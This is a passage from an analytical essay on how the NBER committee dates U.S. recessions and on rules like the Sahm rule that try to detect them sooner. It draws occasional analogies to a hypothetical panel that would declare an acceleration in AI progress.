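This is a very strict standard. A committee that waits because of a small risk must think an error would do far more harm than a delay. Frankel's other answers are consistent with this. When asked how much importance investors, workers and consumers should attach to the April statement, he replied, "Probably none."

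On 20 September 2010, the committee named June 2009 as the trough. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010*, the committee had waited for the revisions to GDP and gross domestic income that the BEA published on 30 July and 27 August. By then, the average of the two measures was 3.1% above its low but still 1.3% below its earlier peak. The committee judged the recovery long and strong enough that any new decline would be a separate recession.

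The choice of month again required judgement. Most of the monthly output measures reached their lows in June, but real income and hours worked bottomed out in October and employment in December. Strong growth in GDP and gross domestic income in the fourth quarter of 2009 ruled out the later months. In April Frankel already thought the trough had probably fallen in the second or third quarter of 2009. Waiting another five months made the date more exact and reduced the risk that a relapse would undermine the call, but it did not change the basic conclusion.

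### Four months in 2020

The pandemic recession was much easier to recognise. Frankel wrote in the Belfer Center's *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (2020) that the data led to the same conclusion as "looking out the window". Payroll employment, household spending and real personal income less transfers all peaked in February 2020. According to IndustryWeek's *Coronavirus Recession Began in February, Trade Group Says* (2020), unemployment reached 14.7% in April.

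The doubt in 2020 was whether the decline would last long enough to count as a recession. Unemployment had unexpectedly dropped by 1.4 percentage points in May, so the decline might already have ended when the committee made its announcement on 8 June. The committee's December 2008 definition of a recession had included the words "lasting more than a few months", but the opening definition in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* left them out. The committee explained in its final comments that the fall in employment and production was unprecedented in size and had reached the whole economy, so it counted as a recession even if it proved brief.

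The 2020 decision stretched the committee's usual definition of a recession, since the decline turned out to last only two months. Otherwise, the committee would have had to say that there was no recession when almost 15% of the labour force was out of work. The decision did meet the committee's usual condition for naming a peak, because the decline was already deep enough to count as a recession even if recovery began immediately.

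The committee normally discounts unemployment insurance claims because the monthly employment surveys are more reliable, but in 2020 the claims helped it establish how far activity had fallen by the end of March. The surveys cover the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and most of the job losses that March came later. Claims are reported weekly, and they reached unprecedented levels in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March.

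A second problem with the payroll survey is that it counts people on paid furlough as employed. The household survey does not, so the committee considered both. It chose the fourth quarter of 2019 as the quarterly peak because GDP, gross domestic income and employment in the household survey all fell in the following quarter. It largely disregarded average payroll employment, which rose between the two quarters.

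Policymakers again acted before the committee did. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to nearly zero on 15 March, and Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion later that month, ten weeks before the committee's announcement. Anyone using the two-quarter rule could not have identified the recession until 30 July, when the BEA was due to publish its first estimate for the second quarter.

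The committee took much longer to announce the 2020 trough than the peak. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* says that all the indicators the committee considered pointed clearly to April 2020. The committee still waited 15 months, as long as it had for the trough of June 2009, when the indicators disagreed. Since the month was clear, the delay must have come mainly from the risk of a relapse. In June 2020 Frankel thought a second downturn quite likely, and wrote that the committee waits until GDP has regained its earlier peak or come close. On current figures, GDP passed its late-2019 level in the first quarter of 2021.

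The depth of the fall therefore made the peak easy to declare, because nothing that happened next could make the decline look minor. But it also made the trough harder to declare, since the economy had to recover a long way before a new downturn would clearly be a separate recession.

### Why some announcements come sooner

The next table, which uses current GDP figures from FRED, shows a similar pattern in the earlier recessions. For each peak, it gives growth in the weakest quarter that ended in the following six months, and for each trough, growth in the strongest. Growth is again an annual rate in percent.

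| Recession | Weakest quarter after the peak | Lag for the peak, in months | Strongest quarter after the trough | Lag for the trough, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | −8.0 | 5 | +7.7 | 12 |
| 1981–1982 | −4.3 | 6 | +5.4 | 8 |
| 1990–1991 | −3.6 | 9 | +3.2 | 21 |
| 2001 | −1.6 | 8 | +3.4 | 20 |
| 2007–2009 | −1.7 | 12 | +4.4 | 15 |
| 2020 | −28.0 | 4 | +34.9 | 15 |

The committee announced the three sharpest declines soonest, in order of size. It took eight to twelve months to announce the three milder ones. Six cases are not many, and the committee did not have today's figures when it decided, but this is the pattern one would expect if speed depends on the size of a change relative to the noise in the data. Between the end of 2008 and July 2009, the BEA lowered its estimate for the first quarter of 2008 by 1.6 percentage points, enough to turn growth into decline. An error of that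 size would have been trivial compared with the fall in the second quarter of 2020.

The committee also tended to announce troughs earlier when the recovery was stronger, except in 2020. That recovery began with by far the fastest growth in the table, yet the committee took almost twice as long to announce the trough as it had after the 1981–1982 recession. It waited despite clear data because members still feared having to retract the date.

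Current measures of AI progress resemble the data of early 2008 more than those of spring 2020. METR's time horizons have such wide margins of error that a modest acceleration could go undetected for many months, though a sudden tenfold jump could not. This noise limits how soon any panel could be confident, but its members would still have to decide how much confidence to require before declaring an acceleration. If they thought a late declaration would do more harm than a false alarm, they could accept weaker evidence than the NBER committee would, and retract the declaration if it proved wrong.

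## 2022 and 2026: weak indicators without a declared recession

In December 2008 the committee relied on falling employment to declare a recession when the GDP figures were ambiguous. Output and employment diverged again in early 2022, when GDP fell while employers were hiring quickly, and in the first half of 2026, when output grew while one of the two official employment surveys showed fewer people in work. The committee has not declared a recession in either case.

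### Two falling quarters in 2022

On 28 July 2022 the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 0.9% in the second quarter. It had also revised its estimate of the first-quarter fall from an initial 1.4% to 1.6%. The two declines met the two-quarter rule, and the official figures continued to meet it until September 2024, when the bureau's annual revision changed the second-quarter fall to growth of 0.3% and reduced the first-quarter fall to 1.0%.

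The week before the July 2022 GDP release, the White House argued in a statement that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP do not officially qualify as a recession. The Dispatch's *Who Decides What a Recession Is?* quotes Fox News correspondent Jacqui Heinrich on the later charge that the administration was "redefining what a recession is".

The charge had little historical basis. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had long described designating recessions as the job of the NBER's committee. The two-quarter rule may itself have come from a White House adviser. *The Economic Impact of Recession Announcements* (Eggers, Ellison and Lee, 2020) traces it to Arthur Okun, who advised President Lyndon Johnson and reportedly saw that the rule would let the administration deny that a recession was taking place. By 1970 the *Financial Times* was calling it "the official definition", though Okun said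 he had meant it as an empirical description. Wall's *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions* calls it the Shiskin rule and says economists generally use it only as a warning sign.

The rule's record gave the critics a better argument. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that the economy had been in recession each of the previous ten times GDP fell for two consecutive quarters. Robert Hall, still the committee's chair, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the committee had ever declined to declare a recession after two negative readings. The administration also had an obvious interest in the answer. Joe Biden's advisers deferred to the committee in 2022, when its definition suited the president, whereas George W. Bush's advisers had replaced the committee's starting date in 2004 with one that suited him.

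All four of the committee's standing objections to the rule applied in 2022:

- Payrolls were growing strongly. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen put the gain at almost 400,000 jobs a month.
- The decline was shallow. As first reported in July, the two declines together came to only about 0.6% of GDP.
- Gross domestic income had grown in the first quarter.
- The monthly series did not turn together. Wholesale and retail sales had peaked in January, while employment was still rising.

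Most economists expected this answer. In a June 2022 survey by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, 2% of the macroeconomists who responded thought the NBER would declare a recession in 2022, while 68% expected one in 2023. The committee has not declared a recession for either year, so most respondents were right about 2022 but wrong about 2023.

The 2024 revision also removed the exception to the two-quarter rule's record, because GDP no longer fell for two consecutive quarters in 2022. Brian Riedl of the Manhattan Institute had suggested before the July 2022 release that a small fall might later be revised to a small increase. In Britain, newspapers similarly announced a recession in April 2012 that revised figures erased in June 2013. If the committee had followed the two-quarter rule in 2022, it would have had to retract a recession for the first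 time.

There seems to be no direct evidence, such as repeated polling, of how the dispute affected trust in the committee. The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. Riedl expected the Biden administration to "work the refs", but also said that the facts were not necessarily against it and that any serious academic research on recessions uses the NBER's dates. The NBER's spokesman, Charles Radin, distanced the organization somewhat from the White House by saying that it makes no claim to be the "official" arbiter. But these are the views of people who follow economic policy closely, and someone who first heard of the committee that summer may well have taken it for part of the administration's defence.

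Hall's rule was not to comment on economic data, so other people had to explain the committee's position. Frankel's page *Business Cycle Dating Committee* lists a June 2022 article titled "No, the US is Not in Recession". Not commenting protects the committee from appearing to take sides, but it also lets politicians speak for it.

### Growing output and weak employment in 2026

In 2026 the output and employment indicators conflict, and so do two surveys of employment. From June 2025 to June 2026, the survey of employers showed a gain of 506,000 jobs, while the survey of households showed employment falling by more than a million, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Payroll growth in the first half of 2026 was modest, averaging 73,000 jobs a month in the first quarter and 77,000 in the second, according to Sheehan's *Last Week in Review*. That was still an improvement on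 2025, when payrolls grew by an average of only 9,700 a month, the weakest outside a recession since 2002, according to Fortune (2026).

The divergence narrowed in the autumn. In early November, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reported that all its measures of employment were rising, unlike in the first half of the year, though more slowly than output. Payrolls then fell again in November. The table gives the readings available on 4 December 2026. The employment figures come from Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) and Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). The other figures come from Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

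| Measure | Latest reading |
|---|---|
| Payroll employment | Up 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October, down 6,000 in November |
| Employment in the household survey | Up 22,000 in November |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025 |
| GDP | Up at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter |
| Average of GDP and gross domestic income | Up at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter |
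| Real consumer spending | About flat over the latest two months |
| Industrial production | Growth since January 2025 revised down by about 1.4 percentage points |

The November fall of 6,000 payroll jobs is too small to mean much, because revisions could easily turn it into a gain. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' third estimate differed from its first by an average of 53,000 jobs, up or down. For September, the bureau first reported a gain of 29,000, as Econbrowser noted in October. It raised the gain to 60,000 a month later and then cut it to 3,000.

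Economists disagreed about what the November jobs report meant. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics calling it "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy at full employment cannot add many jobs. Rainey writes that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Federal Reserve officials seemed more worried about overheating than recession. Brown reports that observers widely expected them to raise interest rates the following week.

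The committee appears to have issued no statement about 2026. When the NBER last revised its FAQ, in October 2025, the most recent turning point was still the trough of April 2020. The lack of an announcement does not yet rule out a recession, because the committee has taken up to twelve months to announce a peak, and even a peak in January 2026 would be only eleven months old in December. The growth in output is much better evidence against a recession. In 2003 the committee gave rising GDP more weight than falling employment, and the payroll figures show no fall in employment for the first half of 2026.

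The committee's silence about 2022 now amounts to a decision that there was no recession. A peak at the start of that year would be more than four years old, several times the longest delay on record between a peak and its announcement. The committee has never had a procedure for announcing that no recession occurred, so people have to infer it from the passage of time. This works tolerably for recessions because the usual delays are well known. A new panel on AI would have no such history, so nobody could tell whether its silence meant that progress had not accelerated, that the evidence was unclear or that the members had not met. It would need to report on a fixed schedule, even when it had nothing to declare.

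### Defining a recession by slack

Romer and Romer propose defining a recession by rising slack, not falling activity. Employment and output usually have different trends, so one can decline persistently while the other grows. Slack has no trend, and slack in the labour market generally moves with slack in production. In cases like 2022 and 2026, this definition would help because the committee would have to choose between jobs and output less often.

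In the Romers' Japanese example, potential output, the level the economy can sustain, grew by only 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2019, by the Bank of Japan's estimate. Of the four candidate recessions in that period, only the sharp fall in the second quarter of 2014 looked unusual. The Romers found similar episodes in France and Germany in 2012–2013 and in Italy in 2018. They doubted that economists or the public would call it a recession if an economy shrank smoothly along its trend, perhaps because its population was shrinking, while unemployment stayed steady.

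The household survey in 2026 comes close to that hypothetical case. Employment fell by more than a million in a year, but the unemployment rate hardly changed because the labour force also shrank, partly due to lower immigration. With fewer people arriving, employers need to create fewer jobs to keep unemployment low, which is why Brown writes that weak job growth may no longer be a sign of a weak economy. On the Romers' definition, there was no recession in the first half of 2026 unless slack rose without showing up in the unemployment rate.

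It could hide one if people had left the labour force because they could not find work. Fortune describes a "no hire, no fire" labour market in which people who have lost a job, or are looking for their first, struggle to find one. But most other evidence points to a smaller supply of workers. The Washington Examiner's *What Friday's jobs report means for the economy and Trump* reports that the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 was near its all-time high in July. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 4* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment insurance averaged 194,000 a week over four weeks, matching their one-year low.

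The slack definition also clearly rules out a recession in 2022. Employers were adding jobs much faster than the population was growing, so slack in the labour market was shrinking, and a small fall in GDP would not have raised the possibility of a recession. In both years the definition gives the same result as the committee, which declared no recession, but for a simpler reason.

Its weakness is that nobody observes the normal level of activity. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Econbrowser, judged in December that a three-month average of 47,000 new jobs a month was close to the number needed to keep unemployment steady. The Washington Examiner had put that number at a few thousand. If the economy added 20,000 jobs a month, slack would be rising by the first estimate and falling by the second. Unemployment can also rise because more people start looking for work, which is one explanation for why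 the Sahm rule signaled a recession in 2024 that the committee never declared.

### Relying on the government's figures

Michael Bordo, an economic historian at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg News that people respected the NBER's dates partly because they were "totally independent of government". The committee does make its judgements independently of government, but federal statistical agencies produce most of the six monthly series it uses, including both employment series, which come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

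On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau had cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. He accused her of rigging the figures but gave no evidence. Late survey returns routinely cause such revisions, and these were in the right direction. Nine days later, according to Fortune (2025), Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics warned that further revisions could show employment already falling. Figures available a year later showed that it had barely grown in 2025. There is no sign that the dismissal has distorted the data since. The Roosevelt Institute's *Our Surprisingly Resilient Economy Could Use Some Backup from Policymakers* notes that payroll revisions in 2026 have been smaller and less consistently negative. The dismissal may do more harm to confidence in the figures, since people who suspect political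 pressure have less reason to believe good news.

The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 did more direct damage to the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not carry out the October household survey, so that month will never have an unemployment rate. Employers keep payroll records, so the bureau could collect those figures late and publish them with November's in December. If the economy had turned in October, the committee would have had to date the peak without that month's figure for one of its six series. The two-month delay in other data would have mattered little to the committee, which usually waits longer than that, but anyone trying to detect a recession in real time would have had almost no new official data.

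Outsiders can partly check the official figures. Econbrowser compares the official payroll count with data from the payroll company ADP, and in December both showed private employment growing more slowly. In October it also found that an early estimate, which draws on a much fuller count of jobs, was growing more slowly than the official count. A panel on AI would have fewer such checks on AI companies' internal figures, and the companies could stop publishing them at any time.

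### What a declaration changes

The 2022 argument was about whether to use the word "recession", a choice that did not change the GDP figures. Eggers, Ellison and Lee tested whether the word itself affects the economy. They used the two-quarter rule because newspapers in most countries follow it, even when growth is so close to zero that chance largely determines whether it is positive or negative.

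They use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary threshold. They took quarters for which GDP had fallen two quarters earlier and sorted them by the first published growth figure for the previous quarter. Newspapers could announce a recession if that figure was slightly negative, but not if it was slightly positive. Economic conditions should be nearly the same in both groups, so a sudden difference at zero is probably an effect of the announcement. The data cover 39 countries and 2,907 quarters, including 233 in which the previous quarter's growth was within half a percentage point of zero.

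Research assistants first read the main newspapers in 14 countries to check that the threshold mattered. The chance that they judged a country to be definitely in recession was 5.0% when growth was just above zero and 62.5% when it was just below. The next table gives the estimated effects of crossing the threshold. Its last column allows for lasting differences between countries. Growth rates are quarterly, not annual.

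| Outcome in the quarter of the announcement | Basic estimate | Allowing for country differences |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence index | −0.99 points | −0.98 points |
| Business confidence index | −0.36 points (not significant) | −0.91 points |
| Growth in consumer spending | −0.33 percentage points (weakly significant) | −0.21 percentage points (not significant) |
| GDP growth | −0.62 percentage points | −0.65 percentage points |

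The effect on consumer confidence is the most convincing. It barely changes between the two estimates, and the researchers found no comparable drop at other, meaningless thresholds. They also found no sign that governments had pushed growth figures above zero to avoid reporting a recession. They attribute the effect to many consumers paying little attention to economic statistics until a headline about a recession makes them reconsider.

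The evidence for an effect on spending is weaker. The paper's introduction mentions a fall of as much as 1 percentage point, but the main estimate is a third of that and is not statistically significant after accounting for differences between countries. It is also too small to explain the 0.62-point fall in GDP growth. Even if consumer spending makes up two-thirds of GDP, a 0.33-point fall in its growth would lower GDP growth by only about 0.2 points. The paper found no significant effect on investment, government spending or imports, though its estimates for these are too imprecise to rule one out. An earlier study, *The Economic Impact of Economic News* (Eggers and Fouirnaies, 2013), found that the effect was concentrated in countries with smaller social safety nets, where people have more reason to cut back when they fear losing a job.

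These results do not apply directly to the committee. Only eight of the 233 close cases come from the United States, and the study examines newspaper reports published within weeks of the quarter's end. The committee usually announces a recession many months later, when most people have already noticed it, so its announcements probably change behaviour much less. Delay may therefore help a committee record a recession without making it worse.

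The findings give some economic support to the White House's argument in 2022. The second-quarter fall, about 0.2% before annualising, was the kind of close case in which the label seems to matter. An early declaration that AI progress had accelerated might draw more money into AI development and so add to the acceleration, or it might persuade governments to restrain it. A panel could not assume that its announcement would leave the pace of progress unchanged, especially if the announcement came early enough to be useful.

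## Statistical rules that try to call recessions sooner

People who cannot wait for the committee can use a formula. Anyone can apply it as soon as new figures come out, and others can check the result. Some formulas use a statistical model of the economy to estimate the probability of a recession, while others signal one when unemployment rises by a set amount. With both kinds, it is difficult to detect recessions quickly without raising false alarms.

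### Hamilton's two regimes

The economist James Hamilton published the best-known statistical model of recessions in 1989. His Markov-switching model assumes that the economy is always in one of two regimes, which nobody can observe directly. GDP growth varies randomly around a high average in one regime and a low average in the other. Each quarter, the economy has a fixed probability of switching regimes, however long it has been in the current one.

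The model uses only the growth figures. A computer searches for the two averages and the switching probabilities that make those figures most likely. Neither regime has to look like a recession. The search could have split the data into slightly faster and slightly slower growth, with the economy spending half its time in each.

When Romer and Romer estimated a simple version on US data from 1947 to 2019, one regime looked like a recession. Growth averaged 3.9% at an annual rate in the high regime and −1.6% in the low one. The economy was in the low regime 14% of the time, for an average of 3.3 quarters per spell. The growth estimate for the low regime is less certain, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points compared with 0.3 for the high one, presumably because there have been few quarters of recession.

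These estimates also give the switching probabilities. If the average stay in the low regime is 3.3 quarters, the chance of remaining there from one quarter to the next is 69.7%. If the economy also spends 14% of its time in that regime, the chance of entering it from the high regime is about 4.9% a quarter.

The probability of a recession can then be updated in two steps whenever a new growth figure comes out. The first step allows for a change of regime since the previous quarter. If *P* is the previous quarter's probability of being in the low regime, the probability before anyone sees the new figure is:

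prior = 0.697 × *P* + 0.049 × (1 − *P*)

The second step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

new *P* = (prior × *L*) / (prior × *L* + 1 − prior)

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the new growth figure would be in the low regime than in the high one. If growth follows a bell curve around each average, with the same standard deviation *s*, then for a growth rate *y*:

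*L* = exp{[(*y* − 3.9)² − (*y* + 1.6)²] / 2*s*²}

Suppose that *s* is 3.3 percentage points, that the economy was certainly expanding last quarter, and that GDP then shrinks at a rate of 1.6% for three quarters in a row. That rate is the average for the low regime, and is four times as likely there as in the high regime. The probability of a recession rises as follows.

| Quarter of decline | Probability before the figure | Probability after the figure |
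|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 17% |
| Second | 16% | 43% |
| Third | 33% | 66% |

After three quarters of GDP growth typical of a recession, the model's probability of recession is still only 66%. By then an average recession would be almost over. The government publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so this reading would arrive about ten months after the recession began, compared with the 7.3 months the committee has taken on average to announce a peak.

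GDP alone is slow to signal a recession because it is noisy. The two averages are 5.5 points apart, less than twice the assumed standard deviation, so many quarters could plausibly belong to either regime. Recessions are also rare, so the probability starts low and needs strong evidence to rise. A single severe quarter can be strong enough. Under the same assumptions, one at −8.0%, the rate in the spring of 1980, would lift the probability from 5% to 84%. The committee was also quickest to announce the sharpest declines. But the weakest quarters soon after the peaks of 2001 and 2007 were −1.6% and −1.7%, so the slow case in the table is realistic.

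More indicators would help because their random errors partly cancel out. If employment were as informative as GDP and its errors were completely independent, the two likelihood ratios would multiply. One quarter's figures would then raise the probability of a recession from 5% to 45%, instead of 17% with GDP alone, and a third such indicator would raise it to 77%. The actual gain is smaller because real indicators share some of their errors. A strike or a hurricane, for example, lowers output and employment together. Monthly series also provide new evidence three times a quarter.

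The Romers' results support using several series. They estimated separate models for GDP, payroll employment and the unemployment rate, and found that the average of the three recession probabilities matched the committee's dates even more closely than GDP alone. They averaged the results because a single joint model gave almost no weight to GDP, the most volatile of the three.

However, their probabilities use the whole sample, so the reading for early 2008 draws on figures from 2009 and later. This is reasonable for their purpose of showing that recessions are real events, but the probabilities don't show that anyone could have recognised those recessions at the time.

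### A test on the data available at the time

A fair test has to use the figures available at the time. In *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, Chauvet and Piger (2005) assembled unrevised data on employment, industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, and personal income, and simulated the results two formal methods would have given over the previous 30 years.

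One method was a Markov-switching dynamic-factor model. It splits the movement of each series into a component that all four share and noise specific to that series. The shared component represents the state of the economy and switches between two regimes, as GDP growth does in Hamilton's model. The other was an algorithm that makes no assumptions about regimes. It marks the peaks and troughs of each series separately, then looks for a common date.

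Both methods accurately identified the committee's turning points, with no false alarms. Both, especially the Markov-switching model, also identified troughs significantly sooner than the committee did. Chauvet and Piger report no such gain in speed at peaks.

The results for peaks matter most for a warning, because governments can still soften a recession once it has begun, and firms and households can still prepare. The methods saved the most time in identifying troughs, where prompt news is less useful, though it can help officials decide when to withdraw emergency support.

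The difference probably comes from why the committee delays. After a trough, it waits a long time to rule out a relapse because it has a reputation to protect, and a formula can skip that wait. Near a peak, the delay comes more from the data, so a formula that uses the same data has the same problem.

*Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat 2025, revised October 2026) reports that Markov-switching models did not signal the 2008 recession until January 2009, a month after the committee had announced it.

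Formal methods also have to weight their indicators, and an algorithm can produce weights that the committee would never accept. *Estimating turning points using large data sets* (Stock and Watson, 2014) compared the weights in several indexes built from the same four series that Chauvet and Piger used. The table shows the weights for two of these indexes: one published by the Conference Board, a business research group, and one from a dynamic-factor model without regimes.

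| Series | Weight in the Conference Board index | Weight in the factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 50% | 7% |
| Real personal income less transfers | 26% | 12% |
| Industrial production | 13% | 58% |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 11% | 23% |

The factor model gives employment and income, the two monthly series the committee relies on most, a combined weight of less than a fifth. In 2001 industrial production peaked months before employment, so the choice between these indexes could have moved the date of the recession. An automatic method removes the committee's discretion over each case, but someone still has to choose the method.

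Stock and Watson proposed a way to rely less on any one index. They found the turning points in each of 270 detailed series and took the month around which most of them clustered. This gives a margin of error for the date, which the committee has never provided. But the method assumes that a turning point occurred within a known period, so it cannot signal that a recession has begun.

### The Sahm rule and its signal in 2024

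The committee leaves the unemployment rate off its list of indicators, partly because unemployment often keeps rising after a trough. That lag doesn't matter for a rule that only has to detect the start of a recession. Unemployment usually rises soon after a peak, the figures come out monthly, and later revisions are small.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the most widely followed unemployment rule in 2019. She wanted a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that money would go out early in a recession without waiting for Congress to pass a law. If *u*(*t*) is the unemployment rate in month *t*, the first step is to smooth it over three months:

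*ū*(*t*) = [*u*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t* − 2)] / 3

The indicator compares this average with its lowest value in the previous 12 months:

*S*(*t*) = *ū*(*t*) − min[*ū*(*t* − 1), …, *ū*(*t* − 12)]

The rule signals a recession when *S*(*t*) reaches 0.50 percentage points. For example, it would signal one if the three-month average had fallen to 3.6% during the past year and then risen to 4.1%. The level of unemployment doesn't matter. In an interview quoted in Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026), Sahm explained that countries enter recessions from both high and low unemployment, and that even a modest rise can "start to snowball".

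Michaillat and Saez (2024) report in *Has the Recession Started?* that the rule identified all nine recessions from 1960 to 2022 with no false alarms. On average, it detected them 2.1 months after they began. It was slowest in the recession that began in December 1973, which it detected only in June 1974.

The indicator does much worse before 1960. It rose to 0.6 points in 1959 without a recession, a false alarm that a slightly higher threshold could have prevented. But it reached 4 points in 1934, also without a recession, and never went above 1.5 in the recession of 1990–1991, so no single threshold could classify both cases correctly.

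The threshold also varies between countries. Econbrowser applied the rule to Australia with a threshold of 0.75 points, which Australia's central bank prefers. A surprise jump in unemployment in November 2026 did not reach that threshold.

In the United States, the data for July 2024 triggered the rule, with the indicator at 0.53 points. The standard version uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. Using unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez calculated 0.49 for July and 0.54 for August, so without rounding the signal would have come a month later.

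No declared recession followed the signal. By December 2026 it was 29 months old, well past the longest the committee has taken to announce a peak, so by the committee's standard it was a false alarm.

If Sahm's payments had been law, the government would have sent them out at a poor time. In August 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.2% and the vacancy rate, the number of unfilled jobs as a share of the labour force, was 4.6%. Michaillat and Saez estimate the efficient unemployment rate as the square root of the product of these two rates, which gives 4.4%. Unemployment was below that, so by their measure the labour market was still slightly too tight, and extra spending would have tightened it further. They note that there is no direct link between the value of a recession indicator and good policy.

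The rule can still be a good trigger for payments despite one false alarm. Late help in a real recession may do far more harm than an unnecessary payment, so it's reasonable to accept some false alarms in exchange for speed.

The rule's perfect record before 2023 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the nine recessions had already happened when Sahm chose the threshold. Since she proposed the rule, it has been right once and wrong once. It was right in 2020, when the economic collapse was obvious without it.

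### Adding job vacancies

Michaillat and Saez tried to make the signal faster and more reliable by adding job vacancies. When demand for goods and services falls, employers lay people off and advertise fewer jobs, so unemployment rises while vacancies fall. Other changes in the labour market usually produce a different pattern. If firms and workers become worse at finding each other, for instance, unemployment and vacancies both rise.

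They therefore built a vacancy indicator to match Sahm's. It measures how far the three-month average of the vacancy rate has fallen below its highest value of the past 12 months. Their recession indicator is the smaller of the two:

*x*(*t*) = min[rise in unemployment, fall in vacancies]

The combined indicator can be high only if unemployment has risen and vacancies have fallen. This makes it rise more slowly than the unemployment indicator, but also makes it less noisy. In June 2003 the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 points without a recession, so Sahm's threshold could not be lower. The vacancy indicator was much lower that month. In 1967 the vacancy indicator rose misleadingly, but the unemployment indicator did not confirm the rise. Because the combined indicator avoids most of these errors, Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold to 0.3 points.

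In data from 1960 to 2022, their rule detected recessions 0.8 months after they began, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. It was slower only in 2008, because vacancies were slow to fall. It also identified all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that the same kind of rule, with a threshold of 0.29 points, also raised fewer false alarms than the Sahm rule in Japan.

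An official using the rule would have received the warning somewhat later than these average delays suggest. Michaillat and Saez date a signal to the month before the indicator crossed the threshold if the earlier month's reading was closer to the threshold, and each month's figures come out in the first week of the following month. In the 2025 version of his later paper, Michaillat gave average delays of 1.2 months for the vacancy rule and 2.7 months for Sahm's.

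A second threshold turns the indicator into a probability. Every recession since 1960 had eventually taken it to at least 0.8 points, so Michaillat and Saez treated a reading above that level as certain. Between the two thresholds, the probability of a recession is:

*p* = (*x* − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3)

In August 2024 the indicator stood at 0.54, which implied a 48% probability of recession. They wrote that the recession might have begun as early as March. But the estimate was sensitive to the sample period. When they extended the data back to 1929, they had to lower the upper threshold to 0.6 because of a single recession, in 1937, and the same reading then implied a probability of 80%.

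The committee never declared such a recession, so this signal was another false alarm. The rule relies on errors in unemployment and vacancies happening at different times, but in 2024 both indicators were misleading at the same time. Vacancies had been falling from extraordinary post-pandemic highs, and unemployment was rising partly because more people were looking for work. Michaillat and Saez had described their vacancy indicator's rise, which began in 2022, as misleadingly early, but they expected the unemployment data to correct for it.

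### The trade-off between speed and precision

The rules so far smooth the data over three months and look back over 12, but there is no particular reason for these choices. Michaillat searched for better ones in the first version of his paper, from June 2025. He varied the amount of smoothing, the length of the look-back, the weights on unemployment and vacancies, and whether changes were absolute or percentage. This gave him 69,212 indicators, each of which he combined with a range of thresholds.

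He kept only the combinations that signalled exactly 15 recessions between 1929 and 2021, the number in the NBER's chronology. More than 2.3 million passed. He called them perfect, but the test only loosely restricted timing, and one of them gave its signals almost 23 years early on average.

To choose among them, Michaillat measured each rule's average delay, μ, and the standard deviation of its delays, σ. A rule with a low μ gives early warnings, and one with a low σ is precise because its delays are similar from one recession to the next. The best rules form a frontier on which a faster rule is always less precise. A policymaker would choose the rule on it that minimises μ + λσ, where λ is the importance of precision relative to speed. A government that needs many months to organise its response would have a low λ and accept a less precise warning.

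Michaillat did not know any policymaker's λ, so he averaged the seven rules on the frontier whose standard deviation was below three months. Their average delay was 2.2 months. With the data for May 2025, they gave a 71% probability that the United States was in recession. When he selected the rules using only data up to 1964, 1984 or 2004, the probabilities were 25%, 83% and 58% respectively. Each of these three sets of rules had detected every recession after its cutoff, up to 2021, without a false alarm, so their past success gave no reason to prefer one probability over another.

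The committee has not declared a recession in 2025, and 19 months have passed. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Michaillat switches from trusting rules that fit the past well to testing how well different ways of selecting a rule would have worked on the next episode. The simulation starts in 1978, when the committee was founded. At each stage, the algorithm selects a rule using only episodes that had already ended, then applies it to what came next.

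Each rule now has a lower and an upper threshold. It gives an early warning when the probability of a recession first rises above zero and a final warning when it reaches 100%. The table compares these warnings with the committee's announcements.

| First month of recession | Early warning | Final warning | Committee's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
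| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| No recession | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

On average, the algorithm's early warnings came 1.2 months after a recession started, its final warnings 4.8 months after, and the committee's announcements 6.3 months after. (Michaillat counts from the month after the peak, so his average for the committee is a month shorter than the usual 7.3.) The final warnings came only a month and a half before the committee's announcements on average, and in the recession of 1981–1982 the final warning came five months after the announcement.

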